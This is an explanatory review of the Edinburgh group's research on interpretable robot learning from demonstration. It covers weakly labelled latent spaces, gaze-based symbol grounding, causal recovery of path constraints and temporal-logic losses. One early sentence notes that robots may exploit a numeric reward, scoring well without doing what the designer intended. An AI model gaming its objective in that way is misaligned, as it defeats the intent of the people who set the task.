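# Subramanian Ramamoorthy's research on interpretable robot learning from demonstration

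## Why the group wants robots to learn structure and not only movements

Subramanian Ramamoorthy is Professor of Robot Learning and Autonomy at the University of Edinburgh, where he leads the Robust Autonomy and Decisions group. Since the late 2010s, he and his co-authors have studied how a person can teach a robot by showing it what to do, and then find out what it learned. In their approach, the robot learns both the movement and something a person can read, such as a scale from "soft" to "hard", a rule about keeping clear of glasses, or a short program.

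Ramamoorthy earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and came to Edinburgh in 2007, according to his profile at the Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy, which he directs. He was also a vice president of Five AI, a self-driving vehicle start-up that Bosch later bought, between 2017 and 2020. He also heads the University of Edinburgh's Generative AI Laboratory (GAIL). In April 2026, the Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy announced his election to the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy. Most of the co-authors relevant here worked with him in Edinburgh's School of Informatics: Yordan Hristov, Daniel Angelov, Michael Burke, Craig Innes, and Alex Lascarides, who studies meaning in language and dialogue. Svetlin Penkov, who worked with him on learned programs, was at Five AI by 2019.

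### What a copied movement leaves out

Learning from demonstration means teaching a robot a task by showing it examples. The teacher may guide the robot's arm by hand, control it remotely, or do the task while cameras record. The Edinburgh group has used all three methods, mostly with a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. The robot records joint positions and camera images, and a learning algorithm fits a function from what the robot senses to what it should do next.

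Hristov, Angelov and colleagues (2019) remark in *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration* that people who are not roboticists find it easier to demonstrate a task than to specify it. The usual alternative to demonstration is a reward, a numerical score that the robot learns to maximise. They add that rewards are hard to specify and that the robot may exploit them by scoring well without doing what the designer meant. An algorithm can also try to infer the reward from demonstrations, which roboticists call inverse reinforcement learning. But Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications*, doubt that it can always reconstruct the reward the teacher had in mind, or even come close enough.

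A single demonstration may not show why the teacher chose a particular path. Suppose a person guides a robot's arm to return a pepper shaker to its place beside the salt, and the path bends around a wine glass on the table. The teacher may want the robot to avoid everything on the table, may care only about glasses, or may have just happened to swing wide. The recorded path fits all three explanations. The difference matters when somebody rearranges the table, because a robot that has copied the path will repeat the bend where there is nothing to avoid and may hit the glass in its new position. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, an earlier version of the work, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) studied this ambiguity by having demonstrators act as careful, normal and aggressive types.

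More recordings do not always help. If one person passes to the left of the glass and another to the right, an algorithm that averages the two paths sends the shaker through the middle. Angelov and colleagues conclude from such cases that a person demonstrating a movement rarely means that exact trajectory. The person means any trajectory with certain features, and the robot should learn those features.

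In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) raise two further problems with copying demonstrations. First, the demonstration may be poor. Teachers get tired, controls lag and hands shake, and if the teacher spills some liquid, a robot that copies the demonstration faithfully will spill it too. Second, and more important in their view, some requirements can be stated in one sentence but take an enormous amount of data to demonstrate. Their example is a speed limit that applies only when something fragile is nearby. To infer it, a robot would have to see fast and slow movements, with and without fragile objects nearby, in many arrangements, and even then some other rule might fit the examples just as well.

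Roboticists outside the group had seen a similar problem. In *Learning grounded finite-state representations from unstructured demonstrations*, Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues (2015) wrote that learning from demonstration often gives a robot little knowledge about the world, so what the robot learns generalises poorly, especially in complex tasks with several steps.

### From words to numbers and back

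For a robot to learn features that a person can name, the names must be linked to what they refer to in the robot's sensor readings and actions. This is called symbol grounding, and it is difficult because one word may correspond to many numbers. In *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement*, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020) taught a PR2 robot to press a sponge on a table, softly or hard. The robot's record of a press includes the effort at each of seven joints over 240 time steps, or 1,680 numbers in all. None of these numbers represents softness by itself, but the difference between a soft press and a hard one seems much simpler, perhaps a single quantity.

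A latent space is the short list of numbers into which a neural network compresses data of this kind. Hristov and Ramamoorthy used eight numbers for each press. The group's usual tool for the compression is the variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes a piece of data *x*, an image or a movement, and returns a mean and a spread for each latent number. The program draws a value from each of these ranges, which gives the latent code *z*. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from *z* alone. Training adjusts both networks so as to make this loss small:

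$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *q*(*z*|*x*) is the distribution the encoder returns, and *p*(*x*|*z*) is the probability the decoder gives the original data. *p*(*z*) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a normal distribution centred on zero in which the latent numbers are independent.

The expression before the plus sign is the reconstruction term, which is large when the rebuilt image or movement differs from the original. As a side effect, it also makes images that look alike end up close together in the latent space, even if nobody has labelled them. Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018) wanted this effect in *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*.

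The Kullback-Leibler term, after the plus sign, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the reference. Minimizing this term alone would move the code of every image to zero, and the code would then carry no information. With both terms, the encoder moves a code away from zero only where this improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the Kullback-Leibler term, weighted by β. Because the reference is fixed, one can also draw a new *z* from it and use the decoder to turn that into a movement nobody demonstrated.

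A latent space is disentangled if each number represents only one factor. In an example from Angelov and colleagues, one number represents an object's horizontal position in the image, another its vertical position and a third its colour. Changing the third number and running the decoder should produce the same object in the same place in a new colour. In an entangled space, the change might also move the object or alter its shape. Images can be reconstructed equally well from both kinds of space, so a low reconstruction loss is not evidence that a person could understand the latent numbers.

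A higher β encourages disentanglement because the latent numbers are independent in the reference distribution, but it does not determine which factors the network will separate. Hristov and colleagues argue that a network trained without labels finds the factors that best explain how the images vary, which may not be the ones the task depends on. For example, its clearest dimension could encode where objects lie on the table while the user is trying to sort them by colour. The group therefore uses the user's own words in training.

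### Reading, checking and correcting

The group argues in several papers that when a robot learns structure, a person can read what it has learned, check it before the robot moves, and correct it without giving new demonstrations.

The group wants what the robot learns to be readable partly because teacher and robot have to communicate. In the 2019 paper, Hristov and colleagues consider a robot that has to stack or cluster objects on request. Its notions of relations such as "on" and "close to" have to match the speaker's. In the 2018 paper, they also want a robot to group things as similar where a person would, and to tell the expert, in terms the expert understands, when it has met something unfamiliar. A teacher can act on a report that an object is of no colour the robot knows, but not on a list of latent coordinates. They acknowledge that what it means to interpret or explain a model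 is under debate, and settle for requirements they think uncontroversial.

In *From explanation to synthesis*, Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019) start from the needs of an industrial robot's operator, who wants behaviour that is easy to verify and a system that is easy to reconfigure after a small change in the task. End-to-end controllers, which use one neural network to map camera images and joint readings directly to motor commands, can work well, but they need a lot of training data and give the operator little to inspect. Burke and colleagues instead propose learning a program in which each step has a target arm pose. Software can draw that pose on the camera image so that the operator can see whether the arm should go there.

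Innes and Ramamoorthy offer a different check. The user writes a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time such as "always" and "eventually", and a formula scores how far a planned motion is from satisfying it. A score of zero means that the motion satisfies the rule for that input. I don't think operators should treat the two checks as interchangeable, because a goal pose shows where the arm will finish but not what it will pass on the way. The score covers the whole path, but it only measures whether the motion follows the written rule, and it is only reliable if the robot has located the objects correctly.

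Ramamoorthy, Innes and Hristov also focus on verification in the group's latest statement of its position, the 2026 book chapter *Structuring Learning from Demonstration to Support Verifiable Robot Control*. They propose that trust in an autonomous system should depend on whether it will function as its makers say, whether the makers know how it will fail, and whether they have evidence of how it will behave after failing to meet a requirement. These are hard to establish for a robot that learned from demonstrations. They argue that this works best when the learning algorithm uses suitably structured models and takes input from experts or end users. The standard is demanding, because knowing how a robot will fail takes more than inspecting its goal poses or finding a score of zero on one input.

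Hristov and Ramamoorthy write that ordinary imitation learning gives a teacher no smooth way to correct or add to a demonstration afterwards, so a teacher who changes the task or moves the robot to a new setting has to demonstrate again. Burke and colleagues make the same point about end-to-end controllers, where a change often means collecting more data and retraining. Innes and Ramamoorthy want to teach robots the way people teach each other, by showing the task once and then saying what to watch out for. While steering a PR2 through a pouring task, they kept tipping the cup too early because it was hard to see from a distance how near it was to the container. Instead of practising until they had a clean recording, they kept the flawed one and added a rule against tipping the cup before it was close.

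Changing a robot's behaviour without new demonstrations can still require new training. In the pouring case, the network is retrained with the rule as part of its loss. In the system of Burke and colleagues, an operator can change a line of the learned program, such as the number of times a loop repeats, and run it without retraining. In the pouring case, a person can read the rule, which the user wrote, but the network that produces the movement is as opaque as before. People may therefore be able to check and correct a robot's behaviour even when nobody can read what it learned from the demonstration.

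In more recent work, users correct the robot through conversation. A 2025 paper by Rimvydas Rubavicius, Peter David Fagan, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy describes a robot that has to put two Granny Smith apples in a basket without knowing what a Granny Smith is. It learns the concept during the task, from the user's answers to its questions and corrections of its mistakes.

The funding suggests where this work might be useful. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supported the papers on learned programs, temporal logic and pressing with a sponge through a project called Safe AI for Surgical Assistance. A surgeon would want to know what a robot arm will do before it moves. The explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, supported the 2018 paper on latent spaces. The experiments were all done on tabletops,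 with coloured blocks, a sponge, and a cup of rubber ducks standing in for liquid.

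## Tying a network's internal variables to a user's words

Before a teacher's words can shape a latent space, the robot has to identify which object each word refers to. People rarely stop to point during a task, but they look at what they are handling. Penkov, Bordallo and Ramamoorthy used this habit to collect labels automatically in *Physical Symbol Grounding and Instance Learning through Demonstration and Eye Tracking* (2017). Five people wearing eye-tracking glasses each built a tower of five coloured cubes ten times. The program was given a plan for the tower that named an action, an object and a location for each step, but not the cubes' positions or appearance.

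The method relies on the distance between successive gaze points, which averaged 0.81 cm while people handled a cube and 6.29 cm while they shifted their attention to the next thing. The program tries many ways of dividing the gaze record into handling and shifting, scores each division by how well it fits these distances, and takes a weighted average. Each stretch of handling then belongs to one step of the plan. The gaze points in that stretch show where the step's object is, and a picture cropped around them shows what the object looks like.

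Penkov and colleagues located 73% of the cubes to within 10 cm and judged 71% of the learned appearances correct. The cubes were only 6.5 cm wide, so a location could count as correct and still miss the cube. Most of the errors came from noisy gaze data. The method also fails when demonstrators look around for something, because the plan contains no step for searching. A network trained on labels from this method will therefore receive some wrong ones.

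The group combined the same kind of gaze record with instructions in *Grounding Symbols in Multi-Modal Instructions* (2017), and a year later used it to train a latent space.

### One latent number for each kind of word

In the 2018 paper by Hristov and colleagues, the teacher sorts objects on a table and narrates the task, one sentence per step. A parser turns each sentence into an action, a target and a location. For every gaze point that matches a step, the program crops a 100-by-100-pixel image from the headset video and labels it with the words for the target, such as "red" and "juggling ball". The network also trains on unlabelled images of objects that the teacher never mentioned.

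The program also needs to know which words are alternatives to each other. "Red", "blue" and "yellow" form one concept group, a set of mutually exclusive labels for one property, and "small" and "big" form another. The program does not discover these groups: somebody has to supply them. The network then reserves one latent number for each concept group and keeps a few more for everything else, such as where the object lies in the picture. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

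$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i} H(z_i \mathbf{w}_i,\, y_i)$$

The first two terms are those of the variational autoencoder, with an added weight α on reconstruction. In the third, a linear classifier with weights **w**ᵢ predicts the label *y*ᵢ for concept group *i* from the single number *z*ᵢ. *H* is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The colour classifier receives only its own latent number, so the encoder can reduce this part of the loss only by putting colour there. For an unlabelled image, only the first two terms apply. The weights in the experiments differ widely (α = 1, β = 10 or 30, γ = 10,000) because Hristov and colleagues chose them to give the three terms similar magnitudes.

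After training, the program fits a normal distribution to the positions of each label along its axis. Objects unlike any the teacher named tend to end up near zero, between the labelled clusters, because the Kullback-Leibler term pulls every code towards zero and no label pulls these ones away. The program therefore places an extra "unknown" distribution between each pair of neighbouring labels, whose mean and spread are the averages of theirs. A new object gets the label of the nearest distribution, with distance measured in units of that distribution's spread.

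Suppose, with invented numbers, that red has mean −2 and spread 0.3, and blue has mean 2 and spread 0.5. The unknown distribution then has mean 0 and spread 0.4. An object at 0.3 lies 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 spreads from unknown, 1.7/0.5 = 3.4 from blue and 2.3/0.3 ≈ 7.7 from red, so the robot labels its colour unknown, as it would for anything between about −1.14 and 0.89. But there is no unknown distribution beyond the outermost labels, so the robot would call an object at 5 blue even though it is six spreads from blue. The scheme works only if unfamiliar objects land between the known labels, which the loss encourages but cannot guarantee.

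Hristov and colleagues first tested this on 3,500 synthetic images of coloured squares, hearts and ellipses. The labels were "red", "blue", "small" and "big", with none for yellow, green or medium-sized. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant objects a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1. For unknown colours, the full model scored 0.87. Removing the reconstruction term, which leaves a plain classifier with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, lowered the score to 0.29, and removing the labels instead lowered it to 0.23.

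The comparison with the network trained without labels is a little unfair. That network has no designated colour axis, so the experimenters had to assign one, and they found that different axes best explained different colours. The plain classifier's drop to 0.29 is more informative. Hristov and colleagues suspect that it scored lower because it trained only on labelled images, while the full model also had to rebuild the unlabelled ones. If so, the full model had probably seen yellow and green shapes many times without a name for them. Setting aside familiar objects that have no name is useful for a robot, but easier than recognising that an object is entirely new. A test with real objects came closer to measuring this harder skill, because it included a rubber duck and green objects that the researchers describe as previously unobserved. For object types without a name, the full model scored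 0.81 and the plain classifier 0.41.

When the teacher named shapes instead of colours in the synthetic images, the same latent axis came to represent shape. The plain classifier did better for shapes, with 0.97 against 0.70 on hearts and 0.80 against 0.73 on squares. This is probably because a heart and a square of the same colour and size share most of their pixels, so the reconstruction term draws together images that the labels should separate. Reconstruction may therefore help most with properties that change a large part of the picture.

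### From relations to plans

Relations such as "left of" and "on" involve two objects. In the 2019 paper, Hristov and colleagues use one network to compress each object separately into eight numbers. A second network combines two of these codes into a relational code, with one number for each group of relations, such as left–right or below–above. They trained on 6,000 computer-generated scenes of four objects each, which give 72,000 ordered pairs because "A is left of B" differs from "B is left of A".

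The program turns a demonstration into a symbolic plan by tracking the relational code of each moved object and a fixed reference object from frame to frame. If a wide normal distribution around the current code fits the next code better than a narrow one, the program treats the object as moving. It then checks which label's distribution the code falls under and records each change of label, such as from "left" to "right".

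One demonstration usually yields too many steps, because an object moving from left to right has to pass in front of, behind or over the reference object. The program therefore keeps only the steps that occur in every demonstration. If one teacher passes in front and another behind, the program drops both detours and keeps "left, then right". This partly resolves the ambiguity of a single path around a wine glass, but it depends on teachers varying whatever does not matter. If they all pass behind out of habit, "behind" stays in the plan. In the experiments, the inferred plans came closer to the true ones as the number of demonstrations grew, although some never matched, which the authors attribute to objects hiding one another from the camera.

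Hristov and colleagues also removed parts of the training signal to see which ones helped. The table shows how accurately each version identified what moved and when, as several objects moved one after another along one relation.

| Training signal | left–right | front–behind | below–above | far–close | off–on | out–in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation labels only | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
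| With object labels | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| With reconstruction | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| With both | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The full model, which the paper describes as the best, was the best on five of the six relations and the worst on out–in. About 90% of the out–in pairs had no label, compared with 28% to 41% for the other relations. This shortage of labels probably contributed to the poor result, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the version without object labels had the same shortage and scored 0.78.

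In the real-robot experiment, a teacher remotely controlled the PR2 through three tasks, 20 times each: putting a red cube on a purple cup, turning two cups to face each other, and putting a yellow cube in a purple bowl. Another network learned to predict the final pose of the robot's hand from the image and the desired relation, and a standard motion planner could then move the arm there. The robot was already holding the object, so the system did not have to work out how to grasp it. In ten further demonstrations of each task, the predicted poses were most accurate in the directions that mattered. Position errors were lower for "on" and "in" than for "facing", where the cup's tilt matters more. These errors measure how close the predicted pose came to the teacher's, not how often the robot completed the task.

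### Asking for a hard, long, fast press

Hristov and Ramamoorthy extended the method from what the robot sees to how it moves. Each of their 100 demonstrations of dabbing (pressing with a sponge) was labeled with one of ten words. Four words described where to press relative to a red cube (left, right, front, behind), and six described how to press (soft or hard, short or long, slow or fast). These labels are weak because each describes only one aspect of the movement. A teacher who says "this is how you press softly" has not said anything about speed, so the loss excludes the speed classifier for that demonstration. The researchers expanded the 100 demonstrations to 1,000 by adding noise and shifting the recordings in time.

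Five of the eight latent numbers belong to the five concept groups, and the other three are free. The decoder receives these numbers and the camera image, so "left of the cube" can produce a different arm movement when the cube is in a different place. The latent numbers are continuous even though the labels are discrete, because one soft press can be softer than another.

To generate a press for a single word, the program draws all eight numbers from the distribution it fitted to that word. For a combination such as "hard, long and fast", it draws the effort number from the distribution for "hard", the duration number from the one for "long", the speed number from the one for "fast", and the other five from the reference distribution.

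Hand-written rules decided whether a generated press matched its words. A press counted as slow, for instance, if it took more than 80 of the 240 time steps to reach its maximum effort, and as soft if the effort at two arm joints stayed within fixed limits. Hristov and Ramamoorthy chose these thresholds after inspecting the demonstrations and their labels. (As printed, the rule for "short" is back to front, since it requires near-maximum effort for more than 50 time steps. This is presumably a slip.)

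Without labels, only 4% of the presses a variational autoencoder generated for "soft" passed the test, because most came out hard. With labels, 92% passed. But an adversarial autoencoder, a related network that here used a flat reference distribution instead of a normal one, reached 98% with or without labels. The authors think this is because the flat distribution has no peak where the codes can pile up. So for single words, changing the network can sometimes help as much as adding labels. Labels also didn't always make the results reliable. For "fast", they raised the variational autoencoder's pass rate only from 52% to 68%.

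The case for labels is stronger when words are combined. To mix "hard" with "fast", the program needs to identify which latent number represents effort and which represents speed, and only training with labels ties each to a known number. Hristov and Ramamoorthy tested all eight combinations of effort, duration and speed. The two label-trained networks with continuous latent numbers performed about equally well on most of them. Good scores on single words, however, are poor evidence of disentanglement. A third label-trained network, which used discrete categories for some of its latent variables, had scored 98% on "hard" and 84% on "soft" by themselves but did worse than the other two on combinations. Hristov and Ramamoorthy conclude that going from slow to fast in that network changed more than one latent variable.

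The researchers did not run the generated dabbing movements on the robot. Doing so would have required a controller that regulates force as well as position, which they considered beyond the scope of the paper. The rules show that the planned efforts have the right profile, but not that the sponge would touch the table softly. In a second task, pouring, changing one latent number gradually moved the generated path from a red cup to a blue one. Labels also helped in this task. The network without them varied its movements less when the cups were in different places, which suggests that it was not making full use of the camera image.

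### Whether the label guarantees the concept

The case for using labels at all has support from outside the group. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone, without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. A simple case shows why. Let *z*₁ represent colour and *z*₂ size, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and mix them:

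$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new numbers are also independent, with the same mean and variance. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images from *u* as the original decoder produces from *z*. But each number in *u* now depends on both colour and size, and nobody can tell from unlabelled images, however many they have, which code is disentangled. The theorem covers any latent distribution with independent components, and infinitely many such mixings exist.

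Real data might still have enough structure for some method to succeed in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that disentanglement reduced the number of examples a later task needed, and asked for demonstrations of concrete benefits.

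The Edinburgh design avoids the problem identified by the theorem for the properties that the teacher names. In the mixed code, a red object and a blue one of different sizes can have the same *u*₁, so a colour classifier that uses only *u*₁ will make mistakes and the loss will rise. The ability to combine words is also a concrete benefit of the kind Locatello and colleagues asked for. But the theorem still applies to the free latent numbers, because they have no labels. The classifier term also does not penalise the colour number for carrying some information about size, as long as the colours remain separable.

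A network can also predict every label correctly and still have learned the wrong concept. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review a version of this problem called reasoning shortcuts. They mainly consider systems in which a network detects concepts and a fixed logical rule turns them into a decision. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the network learns only from correct decisions to stop or go. If it mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it still stops every time, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the error. In an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the same network may drive at pedestrians.

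The Edinburgh networks have some protection against this. Their teachers provide labels for the concepts, which Marconato and colleagues call the most direct remedy. Reconstruction also helps, because it makes a network less likely to merge things that look different. Processing each object separately, as the 2019 system does, helps too. These measures don't guarantee protection, though. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for all possible combinations of concepts, because a flexible enough network can fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong.

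The PR2 tasks of 2019 show how this could happen. The robot saw "on" only with a red cube and a purple cup, and "in" only with a yellow cube and a purple bowl. A network could have learned "on" as "the red cube is very near the purple cup" and made no mistakes, even in the ten further demonstrations, which used the same objects. The "unknown" category of 2018 might not expose the error, because it can flag an object that falls between two clusters but not a cluster that has the wrong meaning. Marconato and colleagues describe a method that could help. It trains five to ten networks in a way that encourages them to learn different concepts that fit the same labels, and a person then labels the cases on which the networks disagree. For "on", one such case would be the red cube beside the purple cup.

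## Finding the rules behind a demonstration and adding rules it did not show

A teacher may follow a rule without mentioning it, such as keeping a pepper shaker away from the glasses on a crowded table. In the Edinburgh group, Angelov and colleagues try to recover such rules from demonstrations, while Innes and Ramamoorthy let the user write them down afterwards. A survey, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), describes the same two approaches for robotics in general, in which people state a rule or an algorithm learns it from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour.

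### Recovering what a demonstrator avoids

In the pepper shaker experiment, demonstrators guided the PR2's arm from one corner of a table to the opposite one, over randomly placed plates, bowls, cutlery and glasses. The researchers assigned each demonstrator a type. Careful users kept away from everything, normal users avoided only glasses, and aggressive users took the shortest path. Demonstrators also had to show paths that broke their type's rule. For each type, the training data covered 20 scenes with up to ten paths in each, each labelled valid or invalid.

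The network compresses an overhead picture of the table into 15 latent numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular word. Angelov and colleagues describe the path as a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that bends towards a control point. Every path has the same start and end, so two numbers are enough to describe it. A classifier takes all 17 numbers and estimates the probability that the path is valid for a given type of user. The training loss adds the classifier's error to the variational autoencoder's two loss terms.

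The network classified 72% of new paths correctly when trained on one path per scene, and 99% when trained on nine. Versions without some of the autoencoder's terms also approached perfect accuracy as the number of paths grew, so these terms helped mainly when there were few demonstrations.

The same network can repair an invalid path. The program keeps the picture's code fixed, calculates which way to move the control point to raise the estimated validity, moves it a little and repeats this 30 times. In scenes with objects absent from the training data, this made invalid paths valid in 75% of cases for the careful type, 95% for the normal type and 100% for the aggressive type.

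The last figure is not very informative, because the network accepted every random path for the aggressive type. The other two are also less impressive than they look, because random paths would often succeed too. By the network's estimate, a random path suits the careful user with probability 0.43 and the normal user with probability 0.62. If the draws were independent, at least one of three random paths would suit the careful user 1 − 0.57³ ≈ 81% of the time and the normal user 1 − 0.38³ ≈ 95% of the time. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because scenes vary in how crowded they are. Still, a path with only two adjustable numbers is easy to repair.

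To find out which objects matter to each type of user, Angelov and colleagues pasted a picture of one object at a random place in the scene and ran the classifier again on random paths. They added objects because they had no realistic way to remove them from a photograph. The table shows the average estimated probability that a random path is valid.

| Object added | Careful user | Normal user | Aggressive user |
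|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Glass | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Plate | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Bowl | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Cutlery | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

For the normal user, a glass lowers the valid share from 0.62 to 0.48, while a plate makes almost no difference. The researchers infer that the network has learned something like "look out for glass-like objects".

This test is better evidence than a count of the objects people steered around, because it adds one object at a time. If glasses often stood next to plates, a count would make it look as if people avoided both. The plate is also a useful control, because if the network were reacting only to the unnatural edges of a pasted picture, the plate should have lowered the normal user's share too.

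But the test intervenes on the trained network as a surrogate for the person, because Angelov and colleagues say they could not practically run these experiments on people. The table therefore shows what causes the network to reject a path. It reveals the person's rule only if the network reacts to the altered scenes as the person would, and 99% accuracy on ordinary scenes doesn't guarantee that. If the glasses were the only tall, shiny objects, a network that had learned to avoid anything tall and shiny would produce the same table.

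Because the researchers assigned the types, they knew the true rules and could see that the table agreed with them. But real preferences might be more complicated, such as avoiding a glass only when it is full or only when not in a hurry. The table also shows that glasses matter, but not whether the user wants the shaker to avoid them or pass close to them, since the valid share would fall in the same way in either case.

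### Turning paths into distances

In 2020, Angelov and colleagues added a step that sets the distances in the rule. They used a new task, moving a drill across a workbench, with demonstrations from a two-dimensional simulation. People supply the form of the rule, and a constraint solver looks for the largest and smallest distances that fit the demonstrations. Under the rule, no point on a path may come within *T*min of an object. Each point within *T*min + *T*k of object *k* adds a penalty, and the total penalty for a valid path must stay below a set limit.

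For the first of three users, the largest solution has a forbidden radius of 59 pixels and penalty zones that end 135 pixels from one object and 159 from the other. A point 50 pixels from the first object is forbidden, a point at 100 adds a penalty, and a point at 140 is free. In the smallest solution, the forbidden radius is 36 pixels and both zones end at 37. Both solutions fit the demonstrations about equally well, so the demonstrations don't show whether this user starts to care about the first object at 37 pixels or at 135.

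More demonstrations narrow this gap. Good examples lower the maximum forbidden radius. For instance, a valid path that passes 50 pixels from an object rules out a radius of 59. Bad examples raise the minimum, because the rule has to be strict enough to exclude them. If a teacher shows only good paths, the robot will remain unsure how far it must stay from the object.

The penalty formula seems to contain a mistake. As printed, the penalty inside a zone equals the distance from the object, so for the first user's first object, the penalty is 70 at 70 pixels and 130 at 130 pixels. A planner that had to cross the zone would then lower its penalty by passing as close to the forbidden circle as it could. A penalty equal to the zone's edge minus the distance would be 65 and 5 at those points, which makes more sense. This may be only a misprint, but if the solver used the printed formula, the distances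 depend on it too.

### Writing the rule down afterwards

Innes and Ramamoorthy start with a demonstration that may not show the rule the robot should follow. Their network takes the positions of the gripper and the objects and returns the weights of a dynamic movement primitive, a set of equations that moves the arm smoothly towards a goal. The weights determine the shape of the path. Training minimises the average squared distance from the demonstration plus a weighted constraint loss, which measures how badly the path breaks the rule, written in linear temporal logic.

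The constraint loss is built up from simple comparisons. For a requirement *a* ≤ *b*, the loss is max(*a* − *b*, 0), which is zero if the requirement holds and otherwise equals the amount by which it fails. This gives one loss ℓ for each time step, and the temporal words combine them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{always}) = \text{max}^{\gamma}(\ell_0,\dots,\ell_T), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\text{eventually}) = \text{min}^{\gamma}(\ell_0,\dots,\ell_T)$$

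Suppose the arm should stay at least 10 cm from a glass and passes it at 15, 8 and 12 cm in three successive steps. The losses are 0, 2 and 0. With an ordinary maximum and minimum, "always stay 10 cm away" has a loss of 2, because the worst moment counts, and "eventually be 10 cm away" has a loss of 0, because one good moment is enough. Training needs smooth functions, so Innes and Ramamoorthy use soft versions instead:

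$$\text{max}^{\gamma}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma \ln \sum_i e^{x_i/\gamma}, \qquad \text{min}^{\gamma}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = -\gamma \ln \sum_i e^{-x_i/\gamma}$$

The smaller the smoothing value γ, the closer these come to the ordinary maximum and minimum. The experiments used γ = 0.005.

A network that satisfies the rule in its training scenes may break it when somebody moves the glass slightly. The program therefore searches for counterexamples before each update. It shifts the inputs at random by up to 0.01, then takes ten gradient steps towards an arrangement in which the rule fails, staying within that range. It then trains the network on the resulting arrangement.

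Innes and Ramamoorthy first tried four rules on computer-generated curves in a plane. The table gives the constraint loss for each rule. The first two columns of numbers cover single demonstrations, and the other three cover 20 unseen arrangements after training on 100 demonstrations.

| Rule | Single, no rule | Single, with rule | Unseen, no rule | Unseen, with rule | Unseen, with counterexamples |
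|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0695 | 0.0003 | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two objects | 0.1257 | 0.0228 | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0272 | 0.0002 | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Keep to a speed limit | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

The paper describes the constraint loss as almost completely minimised in every single-demonstration task, but it fell by only 8% in the speed-limit task. The learned path cut a corner, which brought neighbouring points closer together. The imitation loss probably limited the reduction, because it compares the robot's position with the demonstration's at each moment, and a robot that slows down falls behind.

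The counterexamples made a large difference only for the band. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the demonstrations seldom crossed its edges, so ordinary training offered few violations to learn from. The search does not prove safety, since ten gradient steps can miss a counterexample.

### How much a loss near zero guarantees

Innes and Ramamoorthy state that a loss of zero guarantees the rule, but only in the limit as γ shrinks to zero. Suppose a rule requires the arm to touch a cube eventually, and at its two closest moments it misses by 0.003 each time. With γ = 0.005, the soft minimum of these two losses is

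$$-0.005 \ln\big(2e^{-0.6}\big) = 0.003 - 0.005 \ln 2 \approx -0.0005$$

The loss is already below zero although the arm never touched the cube, so smoothing can make a rule that contains "eventually" or "or" appear satisfied when it isn't. For a simple "always" rule, smoothing overstates the violation instead. If all 100 steps of a path satisfy the rule, each has a loss of zero, but their soft maximum is 0.005 ln 100 ≈ 0.023.

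Another Edinburgh team, Chevallier and Whyte (2022), ran into this when they rebuilt the method in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*. They found that the original code did not always match the paper. For example, the code defined "not equal" differently and had no loss for "until". They wrote a new version in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that its loss approaches zero as γ approaches zero if and only if the path satisfies the rule. They then generated the training code from the definitions used in the proof.

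In Chevallier and Whyte's rerun, also with γ = 0.005 and 100 points, a path that avoided an obstacle still had a loss of 0.0239, of which smoothing added 0.023. A path that broke an "until" rule by crossing a line slightly too early had a lower loss, 0.0207. Chevallier and Whyte therefore warn against comparing losses between rules. A user can find out whether the robot obeys a rule by evaluating it as true or false on the finished path.

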